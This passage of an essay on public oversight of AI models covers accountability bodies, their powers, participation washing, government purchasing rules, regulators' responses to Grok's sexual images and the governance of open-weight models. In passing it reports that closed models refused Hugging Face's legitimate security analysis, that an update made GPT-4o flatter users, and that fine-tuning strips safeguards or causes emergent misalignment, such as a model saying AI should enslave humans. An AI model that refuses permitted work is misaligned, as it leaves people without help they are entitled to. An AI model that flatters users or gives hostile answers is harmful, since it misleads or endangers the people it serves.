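| Who can end it | The company, by not renewing the money | Members, by leaving, unless a law requires membership | The legislature, or a minister if no law protects it |
| Which models it could cover | That company's | Members' models, perhaps only the most powerful | Any model offered in its territory, as far as the law allows |
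| Likely form of capture | Members avoid angering their only sponsor | Large companies write rules that suit them | The government imposes its own politics, or staff hope for jobs with developers |

Because each host has a different weakness, Just Security argues for several layers of accountability, including oversight boards, civil society watchdogs, academic labs and "user councils". This seems right if each layer has its own job. A company's complaints office can get the records within hours and correct obvious mistakes. An industry body could set a common format for signed transcripts and run the same tests on every member's models. The state should establish the legal right to records, the levy and the duty to respond, but it should not decide the wording of rules about political speech. A citizen panel outside all three could consider disputed questions of value.

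Several bodies can also interfere with one another's work. A developer could follow whichever was most lenient, and a complainant could spend months being sent from one office to the next. Even people who want oversight coordinate little. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four open letters on AI governance from 2026 and found that they shared many concerns but relatively few signatories. A single complaints form would save users from having to find the right office, and the law should specify whose decision prevails when two bodies disagree.

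The overseeing bodies also need separate sources of information. If three bodies each had a 30% chance of missing a serious fault, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But if they all relied on the same summary from the developer, they would all miss any fault the summary left out. At least one body should therefore be able to draw its own sample from the developer's logs, and another should collect reports directly from the public.

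## What powers an overseeing body could hold

An overseer that draws its own sample from a developer's logs may find a serious fault but lack the power to get it corrected. An overseer's powers can range from giving advice to taking a model out of use.

Each power also needs a legal form. A developer can grant a power by public promise and later withdraw it, although US regulators can treat a broken promise to consumers as deception. If the developer signs a contract with an outside body, that body can sue to enforce it. A clause in the company's charter binds its directors, but usually only shareholders can enforce it, and they can vote to remove it. A large customer can set conditions for buying a model. A statute applies even to companies that would not accept oversight voluntarily.

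### Six powers, from advice to suspension

| Power | Legal form it needs | Who enforces it, and how | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give advice | A promise to listen is enough | The press and the public, through criticism | Ignore the advice, or quote only the convenient parts |
| Demand a reasoned response | A contract or statute with a deadline | A court or regulator, by ordering a reply | Send the same vague reply every time |
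| Set the agenda | A contract or charter clause that lets the body choose topics and obtain records | The body, by suing under the contract, or shareholders under the charter | Call the records trade secrets, or settle the matter before the body meets |
| Delay a change | A contract, purchasing condition or statute | A court, by injunction, or a customer, by refusing the update | Make the change in the system prompt, or declare an emergency |
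| Require a revision | A contract, charter clause or purchasing condition; in the United States, a statute only on some subjects | A court, or a customer that withholds payment | Rewrite the text without changing the model, or correct only the version that the customer buys |
| Suspend a model | A statute, or a purchasing condition for one customer's use | A regulator, through fines or blocking | Release nearly the same model under another name |

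A duty to respond places little burden on a company, but even governments often consult the public without one. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared how the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted the public on AI policy. All three acknowledged the comments they received, but neither the United States nor Colombia documented how officials had responded to them. To prevent vague replies, a contract could require the developer to state whether it accepts each recommendation, which sentence will change, and by what date.

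A power to delay changes gives the public time but not the final decision. Britain's House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them. For an AI model, a delay of a few weeks makes the most sense when a change would be hard to undo, such as retiring a model that many people depend on.

A body that can require a revision could order the developer to solve a stated problem, let the developer choose the new wording, and test the result. This is usually safer than writing the wording itself, because the developer knows more about what training can achieve.

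### Consultation and transferred power

These six powers describe what a body can do to a company, but not whether the public controls the body. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for this second question. Their Democracy Levels measure how much of a decision a company or government has handed over to a democratic process, such as a citizen panel. They illustrate the levels with rules on how an AI system may persuade people:

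| Level | Who decides the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone |
| 1 | The company, after a public process that it starts when it likes and on a question it chooses |
| 2 | The public process writes the rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | The public process, and the company cannot veto the result if it is feasible |
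| 4 | As at level 3, and a set event, such as the launch of a new model, starts the process automatically |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place |

Power starts to shift from the company to the public at level 2, where the public's text takes effect if the company does nothing. Advice stays at level 1 even if the company must respond to it, because the company still decides. Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's 2023 exercise at about level 1, and say it could have reached level 2 if the company had set its criteria for accepting the public's principles in advance. They put the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts at level 4 and its advice on Meta's policies at level 1, and add that the Board was never designed to represent the public.

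A higher level isn't always better, since a poor decision by badly informed members is harder to correct when it is binding. Level 3 also has a loophole, because the company doesn't have to carry out decisions that are infeasible. An independent engineer should therefore rule on any claim that a panel's decision is infeasible.

A decision can rank high on one scale and low on the other. For example, a government agency that shuts down a model overnight without consulting anyone uses the strongest power in the first table, but its decision is at level 0 on the other scale.

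### Participation washing

Critics call it "participation washing" when an organization consults people mainly to make its decision look legitimate. Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned AI researchers about it in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They observed that when cities require public workshops for building permits, the workshops can become a performance in which experts ignore what people ask for. They also count unpaid work, such as labeling pictures to get past a website's robot check, as participation, and argue that companies should ask for consent and offer compensation.

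In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined 22 documents about three American public systems. One is software that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to score the risk that a child is being mistreated. The county wrote that community engagement had been a priority and mentioned six meetings about the project, but the stakeholders it named were those such as caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups and a judge. None of the documents shows that the families whose data the software uses took part.

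Pandey and Saxena argue that official records favor input that fits their categories, such as attendance figures and concerns about data security, and filter out demands that an agency not use a system at all. They chose their cases to illustrate different forms of the problem and treat even a partial success as consistent with their theory. The study is therefore better evidence of how participation washing works than of how common it is.

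Oversight in Oakland, California, was a partial success. By law, the city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. However, the commission consisted of nine volunteers without full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office failed to provide documents the commission had requested.

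An AI developer could make its own decision look like the public's by asking a panel which of three tones a companion chatbot should take with teenagers, when the members would rather teenagers not have the chatbot at all. A panel should therefore always be able to choose to keep the existing rule or reject the product. A developer can still ask for advice without misleading the public if it says beforehand that it will make the decision and shows afterwards what it did with the advice.

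*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that links people's contributions to documented changes in an AI system. This would expose a company that consulted thousands of people and changed nothing. But a company could fill the ledger with small suggestions it adopted and record its one important refusal in a single line. Participants should be able to attach their own account of what the company refused.

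### Facebook's user votes

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook held three nominally binding user votes on its terms and policies, promising to follow the result if more than 30% of users took part.

| Vote | Users | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | More than 600,000 | 60 million | Voters backed the new terms, and Facebook adopted them |
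| June 2012 | 900 million | 342,632 | 270 million | Voters opposed the changes, and Facebook adopted them |
| December 2012 | More than 1 billion | 668,872 | More than 300 million | 88% of voters opposed the changes, and Facebook adopted them |

Facebook followed the voters only when they agreed with the company. The changes it adopted in December 2012 also abolished the votes. The figures come from ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*, Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) and *Our Site Governance Vote*, a statement by Facebook vice president Schrage (2012).

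ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that researchers had called the first vote "democracy theatre" and that Facebook would lower the turnout threshold, but it was still 30% three years later. A critic at the Oxford Internet Institute called one of the 2012 votes a farce, partly because Facebook notified only people who had "liked" its governance page, about 0.2% of users. Schrage said the company had also used emails and news feeds to notify users of the December vote.

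Facebook had a fair reason to want a turnout threshold, because 669,000 volunteers out of a billion users may be very unrepresentative. But meeting the threshold would have required about 450 times as many voters. A random sample of 1,000 users could have measured opinion to within about three percentage points, and a panel chosen by lottery can make a binding decision without a turnout rule.

The comment period had more effect than the vote. Schrage says users' comments and discussions with regulators led to clarifications on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliated companies. An overseeing body may therefore do better with a modest power it can use than with a strong one that depends on a condition that can't be met.

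### The government as a customer

The US government has used its purchasing power to influence the values of AI models. President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" set two principles for the language models that agencies buy: they must be truthful, and they must be neutral and nonpartisan. In December, the White House budget director, Vought (2025), issued instructions in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must write both principles into new contracts and should be able to end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a breach. The rules exempt national security systems and don't strictly apply to models that agencies get under free, open-source licenses.

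The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a contract clause that requires the seller to give advance written notice of material changes reasonably likely to affect a model's accuracy, neutrality or safety. The seller must also check every year that the model still complies and, on request, describe the system prompts that shape its behavior. If the department finds a serious breach, it sends a written notice and sets a deadline for the seller to correct the breach at its own expense. It can then withhold payment, suspend particular functions or pursue termination.

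This clause would be a useful model for an overseeing body's own contract because it combines access to information, a duty to respond, and powers to require correction and to suspend. However, officials hold all of these powers. Agency staff can report biased answers, but the public has no part in deciding what counts as neutral.

In *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, Frazier and Reddie (2026) point out that agencies have no standard way to judge neutrality. They cite tests by The Washington Post in which only two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, gave neutral answers to policy questions at least half the time. It is unclear how biased a model has to be before an agency should reject it.

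Frazier and Reddie propose a federal commission that would give difficult cases, such as a legal dispute, to both AI models and panels of people chosen by lottery. The commission would keep the cases secret until the test. Models whose conclusions and reasoning came closest to the panels' would get a significant preference in purchasing. They concede that a model could still score well by copying the public's mistakes. On issues that divide the public, such as abortion, they would instead test whether a model can represent each side fairly.

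A company can avoid purchasing conditions by giving up the sale, or by selling the government a special version without changing the model everyone else uses. The conditions may still affect models sold outside the federal government. Frazier, whose proposed citizens' council would also work through federal contracts, expects other large buyers to prefer models that meet the same standard.

### Grok's images and Claude's shutdown

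In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's assistant, to undress people in photographs. Grok produced such images on a large scale, and some showed children. On January 9, 2026, X limited the image feature in Grok's public replies to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on January 12. Two days later, California's attorney general announced another investigation, and X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The European Commission opened a case later that month.

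The regulators got results within days because many countries already had laws against sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent, and the authorities could threaten fines or block the service. They didn't need to write a behavior policy for Grok. X's first response was to charge for the harmful feature, a narrow fix that didn't make it harmless. In February, Reuters reporters could still get Grok to produce sexualized pictures of people, so a regulator has to test a promised correction. The public's role was limited to complaining. Many of the victims had never used Grok, and no regulator asked a panel of citizens where the limits on editing pictures of people should be.

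The US Commerce Department used an even stronger power on June 12, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, citing national security. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The department lifted it on June 30.

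The models' eighteen-day absence showed that a government can stop an AI product almost at once, but not that it can do this well. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the criticism that the system was arbitrary and acted only after release, and notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models. Under a better system, the government would have published its criteria first and explained why a narrower measure would not work.

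The pressure soon reached OpenAI, which confirmed on June 26 that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organizations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). An executive order that month had set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. Lawfare reports that critics of the draft had feared it could become a licensing system, and that the final version gave the government less than the 90 days of early access first planned. The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in August but kept it from the public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. People outside the government therefore can't tell what would trigger another shutdown, or whether officials followed their own rules.

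### Free speech limits in the United States

A US law that dictated the contents of a model specification could violate the First Amendment, which generally stops the government from restricting speech or forcing people to speak. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue that these documents contain protected speech because identifiable people write them and companies publish them as statements of their values. For example, McMullan and Frazier read OpenAI's Model Spec as allowing some white lies that Claude's constitution almost entirely forbids. Other passages, such as advice to be careful with medical questions, get less protection because they are more like a chainsaw's instruction manual.

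One hypothetical law would require every AI constitution to forbid "wokeness" and every developer to certify its models as biased or unbiased. U.S. courts presume that rules aimed at the content of speech are unconstitutional, and uphold them only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. Requiring a company to put a government-written sentence in its AI constitution looks similar.

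The government could answer that a constitution is a set of machine instructions that happens to be in English. Courts have applied less strict review to laws about what computer code does. McMullan and Frazier think this argument would fail for passages about values, though it might succeed for routine ones.

The legal scholar Salib concludes that an AI model's answers are nobody's protected speech, because the model has no constitutional rights, its developer builds it to say almost anything rather than to convey a particular message, and its user wants to hear something new. The answers would still get some protection, because people have a right to listen to them and use them in their own speech, but the government could regulate them more easily. In Salib's view, rules against deadly outputs would be the easiest to defend, and rules against bigoted ones the hardest.

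Both arguments could be right, since one concerns the document and the other the answers. But they become harder to reconcile as training improves, because the more reliably a model follows its constitution, the more its answers reflect deliberate choices by the company's staff. That weakens the claim that the developer has no message. The courts have not settled the matter. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech.

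Several powers should remain available whichever view prevails. According to McMullan and Frazier, the government can probably require developers to publish their constitutions and disclose plain facts about them. It can refuse to buy models that don't meet its specifications, prohibit help with crimes, and regulate conduct, for instance by requiring an AI agent that carries out a contract to act in good faith. They also think the government could require a short core on public safety and let each company choose the rest.

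A legal duty to respond to the body's recommendations might not survive a court challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A law that made an AI developer justify its rules on political speech might face the same objection. It would be safer for the law to require only facts, such as which recommendations the developer adopted and when, and for a contract to require the developer's reasons.

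A statutory power to delay or block would also need safeguards. Since 1965 the Supreme Court has required film censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow prompt court review. But the First Amendment restricts only the government, so a developer can give a citizen panel power over its specification by contract or charter. This is probably the most secure legal basis in the United States for public control over a model's values, although it requires the company's agreement.

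### Acting before a panel can meet

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and confirmed the first, limited release of GPT-5.6 in late June 2026, an average of one new version every six or seven weeks. A panel that spent four months on each version would finish reviewing the first after two more had come out, so it needs ways to act quickly when necessary and make a full decision later.

A review trigger is an event that starts a review without anyone's permission. For example, the developer and the panel could agree that a review begins if a new version answers more than 5% of a fixed set of election questions differently. A measured trigger like this is better than one that depends on what the developer calls a release, because the developer could call a new model a minor update.

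An interim order keeps a situation stable until the panel can consider it. US federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. An ombudsperson could have a similar power over an AI assistant. The order should be as narrow as possible and require stronger evidence the more people it affects. Blocking one kind of answer, for example, should require less evidence than withdrawing a model from every hospital and programmer that uses it.

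An expiry date is effective only if someone other than the measure's author must approve renewal. Memorandum M-26-04 expires after two years, but the budget director can extend it without anyone else's approval.

Under later ratification, the panel reviews an emergency change after it has taken effect. If the panel refuses to ratify, the developer should have to restore the old rule and get some members' consent before its next emergency change.

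An emergency exception can undermine an approval requirement. In 2021 Detroit began requiring a public hearing and a council vote before police could deploy new surveillance technology. According to Pandey and Saxena, the ordinance lets the police skip approval in "exigent circumstances", which the police themselves define. The campaigner Tawana Petty objected that the police could use repeated extensions to get around the policy. The people who use an emergency power should therefore not define the emergency, and any extension should have a final date.

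The hypothetical rule on naming political candidates shows how these parts could work together. In this example, by September the assistant is allowed to name the candidate who best fits a user's priorities if it has a source for every candidate's positions. The panel decided in spring that an error rate above 5% would justify an interim order, and the developer agreed to this by contract.

| Date | Step |
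|---|---|
| September 14 | A newspaper reports that, since an update, the assistant has attributed party platforms to candidates who reject them. The ombudsperson tells the developer to keep both versions of the model. |
| September 16 | In 300 test questions, the assistant makes this error 45 times, or 15%. The developer has 24 hours to reply. |
| September 17 | The ombudsperson orders the assistant to compare candidates without naming one. The developer adds this to the system prompt the same day. |
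| September 26 | Twelve panel members, chosen by lottery to be on call, hear both sides online and extend the order. Without their vote it would have lapsed on October 1. |
| October 12 | The developer delivers a correction. The assistant makes 3 errors in 300 new questions, so the order ends. |
| November 3 | Election day |
| November 14–15 | The full panel reviews whether the order was justified and whether 5% is the right limit during an election campaign. |
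| December 1 | The review of the rule itself begins, as the developer promised when it adopted the rule. |

If the correction had failed, the order could have lasted at most 90 days, until December 16. By then the panel would have had to adopt a lasting rule or let the old one return.

The full panel met only once, after the election, yet voters stopped getting the faulty recommendations three days after the newspaper's report. If the ombudsperson had been wrong, users would have received plain comparisons for two weeks, a small loss. The developer could try to use up the 24 hours by withholding records or asking for more tests, so the contract should let the ombudsperson decide based on whatever evidence is available when that time has passed.

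## Open-weight and fine-tuned models

In the example about political candidates, every copy of the assistant ran on computers the developer controlled, so it could carry out the ombudsperson's order the same day. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, called weights, and run their own copy. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further to change how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that most models people call open source are only open-weight. Meta, for instance, restricts how others may use its Llama models and does not release their training code.

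If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model when an update made it flatter users, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version, but anyone who had downloaded the flattering one could have kept using it. OpenAI would also have had no logs of their conversations and no list of the businesses offering the model. Someone harmed by a fine-tuned copy may be unable to find out who runs it or which model it came from.

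### Who runs the model

How much of this control disappears depends on where the model runs.

| | Open-weight model on a private computer | Open-weight model offered by a hosting company | Closed model fine-tuned through its developer's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can correct or stop it | Only the person running it | The hosting company and its business customer | The developer and its business customer |
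| Who may have records | That person | The hosting company and the customer | The developer and the customer |
| Most useful remedy | Laws against harmful acts, whatever tool the person used | A duty on the host and customer to keep records and act on complaints | A right for overseers to test the fine-tuned versions |

An overseer would have to search people's computers to supervise private use, and those searches would usually do more harm than the behavior they were meant to find. If someone uses a private model to make and spread sexual images of a neighbor, the police can investigate that act.

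A company that hosts open-weight models can give overseers usage data, much as a developer of closed models can. But a customer who dislikes one host's rules can move the same weights to another host, so rules for a single host achieve little.

A developer that fine-tunes its closed model for customers still holds the weights, so it can test each version and withdraw a bad one. If a bank uses a fine-tuned version, the bank's customers talk to that version, but the public usually sees test results only for the standard model. An overseer should therefore run its adherence tests on a sample of fine-tuned versions too.

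### Downloads and derivatives

Nobody knows how many people use open-weight models, but download counts show which developers' models spread most widely. Most developers post their models on Hugging Face, which hosts nearly three million. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there. By March 2026, people had downloaded the Chinese models in this group 1.15 billion times and the American ones 723 million times. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of these downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama models.

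Hugging Face published its own, higher count in August. The figures below come from *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), by the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, and from a passage of Hugging Face's report that Constellation Research quotes. A derivative is a model made by fine-tuning or repackaging another.

| Developer | Downloads from Hugging Face in 2026, to August | Derivatives on Hugging Face |
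|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2.045 billion | 151,448 |
| Google | 418 million | 82,506 |
| Meta | 227 million | About 58,000 |

People add roughly 200 derivatives of China's Qwen models a day, far too many for any panel to review. Most American open-weight models with more than 100 billion parameters are built on Chinese ones, according to The AI Wire's summary *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Users may not realize that an American company's model has a Chinese base. For example, Cursor fine-tuned its Composer programming model from a large Chinese model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

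Download counts are a poor guide to where a model matters. Automated software tests inflate the totals, as Lambert and Brand acknowledge, while a hospital that downloads a model once and uses it for thousands of patients adds only one. About 44,000 models, or 1.5% of those on Hugging Face, account for 99.2% of downloads. Many of these are small tools that help software search text, not assistants. An overseer that monitored only the most downloaded models could easily miss the one that hospital uses.

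### What fine-tuning does to values and safeguards

A little fine-tuning can undo much of a developer's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this for the open-weight Llama 2 and for the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Even ordinary, harmless training data weakened the safeguards, though less severely, so a business can make its assistant less safe without intending to.

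Fine-tuning can also change behavior unrelated to the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. On selected questions that had nothing to do with programming, the fine-tuned model gave alarming answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant to be, as well as how to write bad code. The questions were chosen to bring out such answers, so the 20% doesn't measure everyday risk, but the finding is a good reason to test fine-tuned models on subjects outside their intended use.

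Protections against tampering have been hard to compare because researchers tested them against different attacks and measured success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models, including some with added protections.

The clearest improvement is in keeping dangerous knowledge out of models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material relevant to biological threats from a model's original training data. The model withstood much more tampering than models with protections added later, although it could still use such material if a user supplied it. This approach would not protect a rule about political balance, because a developer can't remove everything a model might use to write a one-sided speech.

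Some people remove safeguards on purpose and share the modified models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that 1% of new "uncensored" models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models in early 2024, and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. The share has since settled at around half. The people who make uncensored models seem to choose Qwen because it is popular, not because it is Chinese.

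### A complaint about a hospital's assistant

In this invented case, a Belgian hospital offers patients an assistant that answers their questions after an operation. A software firm built it by fine-tuning a Chinese open-weight model on 50,000 of the hospital's past replies to patients, and a cloud company runs it. One Saturday, a woman who had knee surgery nine days earlier writes that her calf is swollen and painful. The assistant tells her that swelling is normal and that she can wait until Monday to call. Her symptoms can indicate a blood clot, which needs attention the same day. She goes to the emergency department on Sunday, recovers, and complains to the hospital's ombudsperson, which Belgian hospitals must have.

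The hospital hands over the conversation, the system prompt and the name of the original model. An engineer then puts her question to four versions of the assistant, 200 times each:

| Version | Answers that failed to advise same-day care |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6 |
| Original model with the hospital's system prompt | 9 |
| Fine-tuned model | 84 |
| Fine-tuned model with the hospital's system prompt | 88 |

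The results suggest that the fine-tuning was the cause. Staff had written most of the old replies to patients a nurse had already examined, so the model learned to reassure people.

| Who | What they can correct | What they cannot correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | It can send messages about symptoms to a nurse from today, and change the system prompt. | The model's training |
| Software firm | It can retrain the model on better examples and warn other hospitals that use it. | The hospital's staffing at weekends |
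| Cloud company | It can preserve records and switch the model off. | The medical advice |
| Original developer | It can warn people who fine-tune the model, and improve the next one. | The hospital's copy |

The ombudsperson should start with the hospital, which chose the assistant and can protect patients immediately. The firm then retrains the model. The engineer repeats the test with other urgent symptoms, because a model that has learned to reassure people about swelling may do the same about chest pain.

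If the firm had fine-tuned a closed model through its developer's service, the developer could also have blocked the faulty version and looked for similar faults in other customers' models. However, the engineer would have needed access to the original model, which the developer might have retired by then. A customer of a British bank could take a complaint about a fine-tuned assistant to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which would judge the bank's conduct whichever model the bank had used.

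### Where the public can still have influence

| Point of influence | Citizen panel | Ombudsperson | Reporting system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to release | Recommends conditions for releasing the weights | Reports on complaints about earlier models | Collects faults during a trial period |
| Published defaults | Reviews the default system prompt and license | Uses the defaults as a standard for judging deployers | Shows which defaults cause problems |
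| Model-hosting site | Advises on rules for removing models | Hears appeals over removals | Connects reports about a model with its derivatives |
| Cloud provider | Advises on its terms of use | Requests records and asks it to act against a customer | Finds faults that several customers share |
| App store | Advises on what apps must disclose | Asks the store who is behind an app | Compares complaints about apps that use the same model |
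| Organization that serves the public | Sets conditions for using an assistant | Investigates complaints and recommends remedies | Alerts others that use the same model |

The decision to release a model's weights matters most because nobody can reverse it. A developer could first offer the model only through its own service for, say, 60 days, then release the weights if users report no serious fault. Researchers and small companies would have to wait, but a panel would get its only chance to influence the model before copies spread.

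A developer's default settings have less influence once other people repackage its model. Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, according to The AI Wire. If a panel persuaded Alibaba to revise a default system prompt, people using the other conversions might never receive the revision.

Hosting sites can remove a model, but other users can upload it again. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* says this redistribution is what keeps such models available. Sites could also pass on warnings. Hugging Face already has a tag that records which model a derivative came from, so when someone confirms a fault in a model, the site could notify the people who fine-tuned it, except those who left out the tag.

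In September, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promises that the site will remain open to every developer and will not require Nvidia's chips. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, describes a Justice Department inquiry into whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. The site's removal rules affect developers worldwide no matter who owns it, so they would be a good subject for a panel.

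Cloud providers can identify their paying customers, and app stores can identify app makers. Both can cut off those who ignore a serious complaint. But they know little about medicine or elections, so they would do better to act on an ombudsperson's findings than to judge every answer themselves. An app store could also require each app to name its model and version. Without this information, the people running a reporting system cannot tell that complaints about ten companion apps concern the same model.

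Hospitals, banks, schools and public agencies are the easiest deployers to hold responsible because they are easy to find, answer to regulators and have reputations to protect. Their purchasing contracts could require the supplier to keep old versions, allow outside tests and correct confirmed faults by a deadline. A city panel could set these conditions for every assistant the city uses, even if the developer is in another country and doesn't know the panel exists.

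### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly the organization that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that when a developer uploads a model to a hosting site, the provider is the developer rather than the site. Chinese and American developers are also providers if they offer the model in the EU.

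Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they need not keep technical documentation for regulators, supply it to businesses that use the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A model does not qualify for the exemption if its license bars commercial use or requires companies with very many users to get special permission. Meta's Llama license requires such permission. A license may contain proportionate safety restrictions, however, so a panel could ask a developer to add some.

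The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents, even if they give the weights away. The Commission can now enforce all these duties, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 left the rules for general-purpose models unchanged, according to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026).

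Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used for the original training. For a model of a given size, the computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text. Suppose the hospital's original model was trained on 30 trillion tokens (pieces of words). The software firm's 50,000 replies contain 1,000 tokens each, so training on them three times uses 150 million tokens. The threshold would be 10 trillion tokens, about 67,000 times as many. The firm is therefore very unlikely to become the model's provider, even though its training taught the model to give dangerous advice.

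The test probably works for its main purpose of identifying people who have in effect built a new model. It is poorly suited to changes in values, because these can take very little computing. However, the guidelines also count a significant change in systemic risk, which someone might cause by stripping the safeguards from a very powerful model. When customers fine-tune a model through a developer's service, the Commission considers who controls the weights, so the developer may remain responsible.

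Providers and deployers of complete AI systems have separate duties. The Act does not apply to systems released under open-source licenses unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency rules, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from deployers' duties. The hospital cannot rely on either exemption. If its assistant counts as a high-risk medical device, the Act's main duties for it begin in August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Ordinary medical device and patients' rights laws already apply.

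Since December 2, 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers general-purpose image generators that lack reasonable safeguards, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* explains. A reporting system could help show that a provider had ignored a known problem. Before the ban passed, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that it could go too far for open-source AI and argued that careful providers should not be liable when others misuse their systems. Limiting liability in this way is fair if the developer took reasonable precautions before release, because the developer can't correct copies that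 others have already downloaded.

### How openness helps overseers

An open-weight model doesn't change unless someone changes it, so the engineer in the hospital case could test the original months after the complaint, even if its developer had since replaced it. Deployers could make this easier by recording a hash, a short code calculated from the model file, so that an investigator can confirm they are testing the same version. A developer also can't retire an open-weight model against its users' wishes, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

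Outsiders can test an open-weight model as often as they like, without asking the developer or revealing their questions. They can examine its parameters as well as its answers. But they can't see how people use it, because the conversations are scattered among thousands of deployers.

Communities can use open weights to set their own rules for a model. Speakers of a small language could hold a panel on how an assistant should address elders or discuss local history, then fine-tune a model to follow the panel's decisions. Mushkani did something similar when he retrained an image generator on Montréal residents' preferences. This gives people more direct power than commenting on OpenAI's Model Spec, but the community then has to pay to run the model, test it for side effects and answer complaints, as a developer would. Open weights also let any group fine-tune a model on values that most people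 would reject.

### Would stricter rules drive users away?

A common objection to overseeing closed models is that people would switch to open-weight ones that nobody supervises. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, but Hugging Face provides one example. After an AI agent broke into its systems in 2026, staff asked leading closed models to analyze the attack code. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The case supports the objection, but it also shows safeguards blocking legitimate work, which is the kind of error an ombudsperson could help correct.

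Companies that switch to open models seem to do so for reasons other than public oversight. 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, reports that open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, a platform for building web apps. The article gives cost and control as the main reasons for the shift. The people it quotes include Hugging Face's chief executive, who benefits from the shift, but the price differences are large. A bank that switches to save money would do so whether or not a citizen panel reviewed its old supplier's rules.

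Researchers could use the June shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 to check whether its customers moved to open-weight models while it was offline and whether they came back. But a sudden shutdown is much more disruptive than a public review, so the result would probably overstate how many people ordinary oversight drives away.

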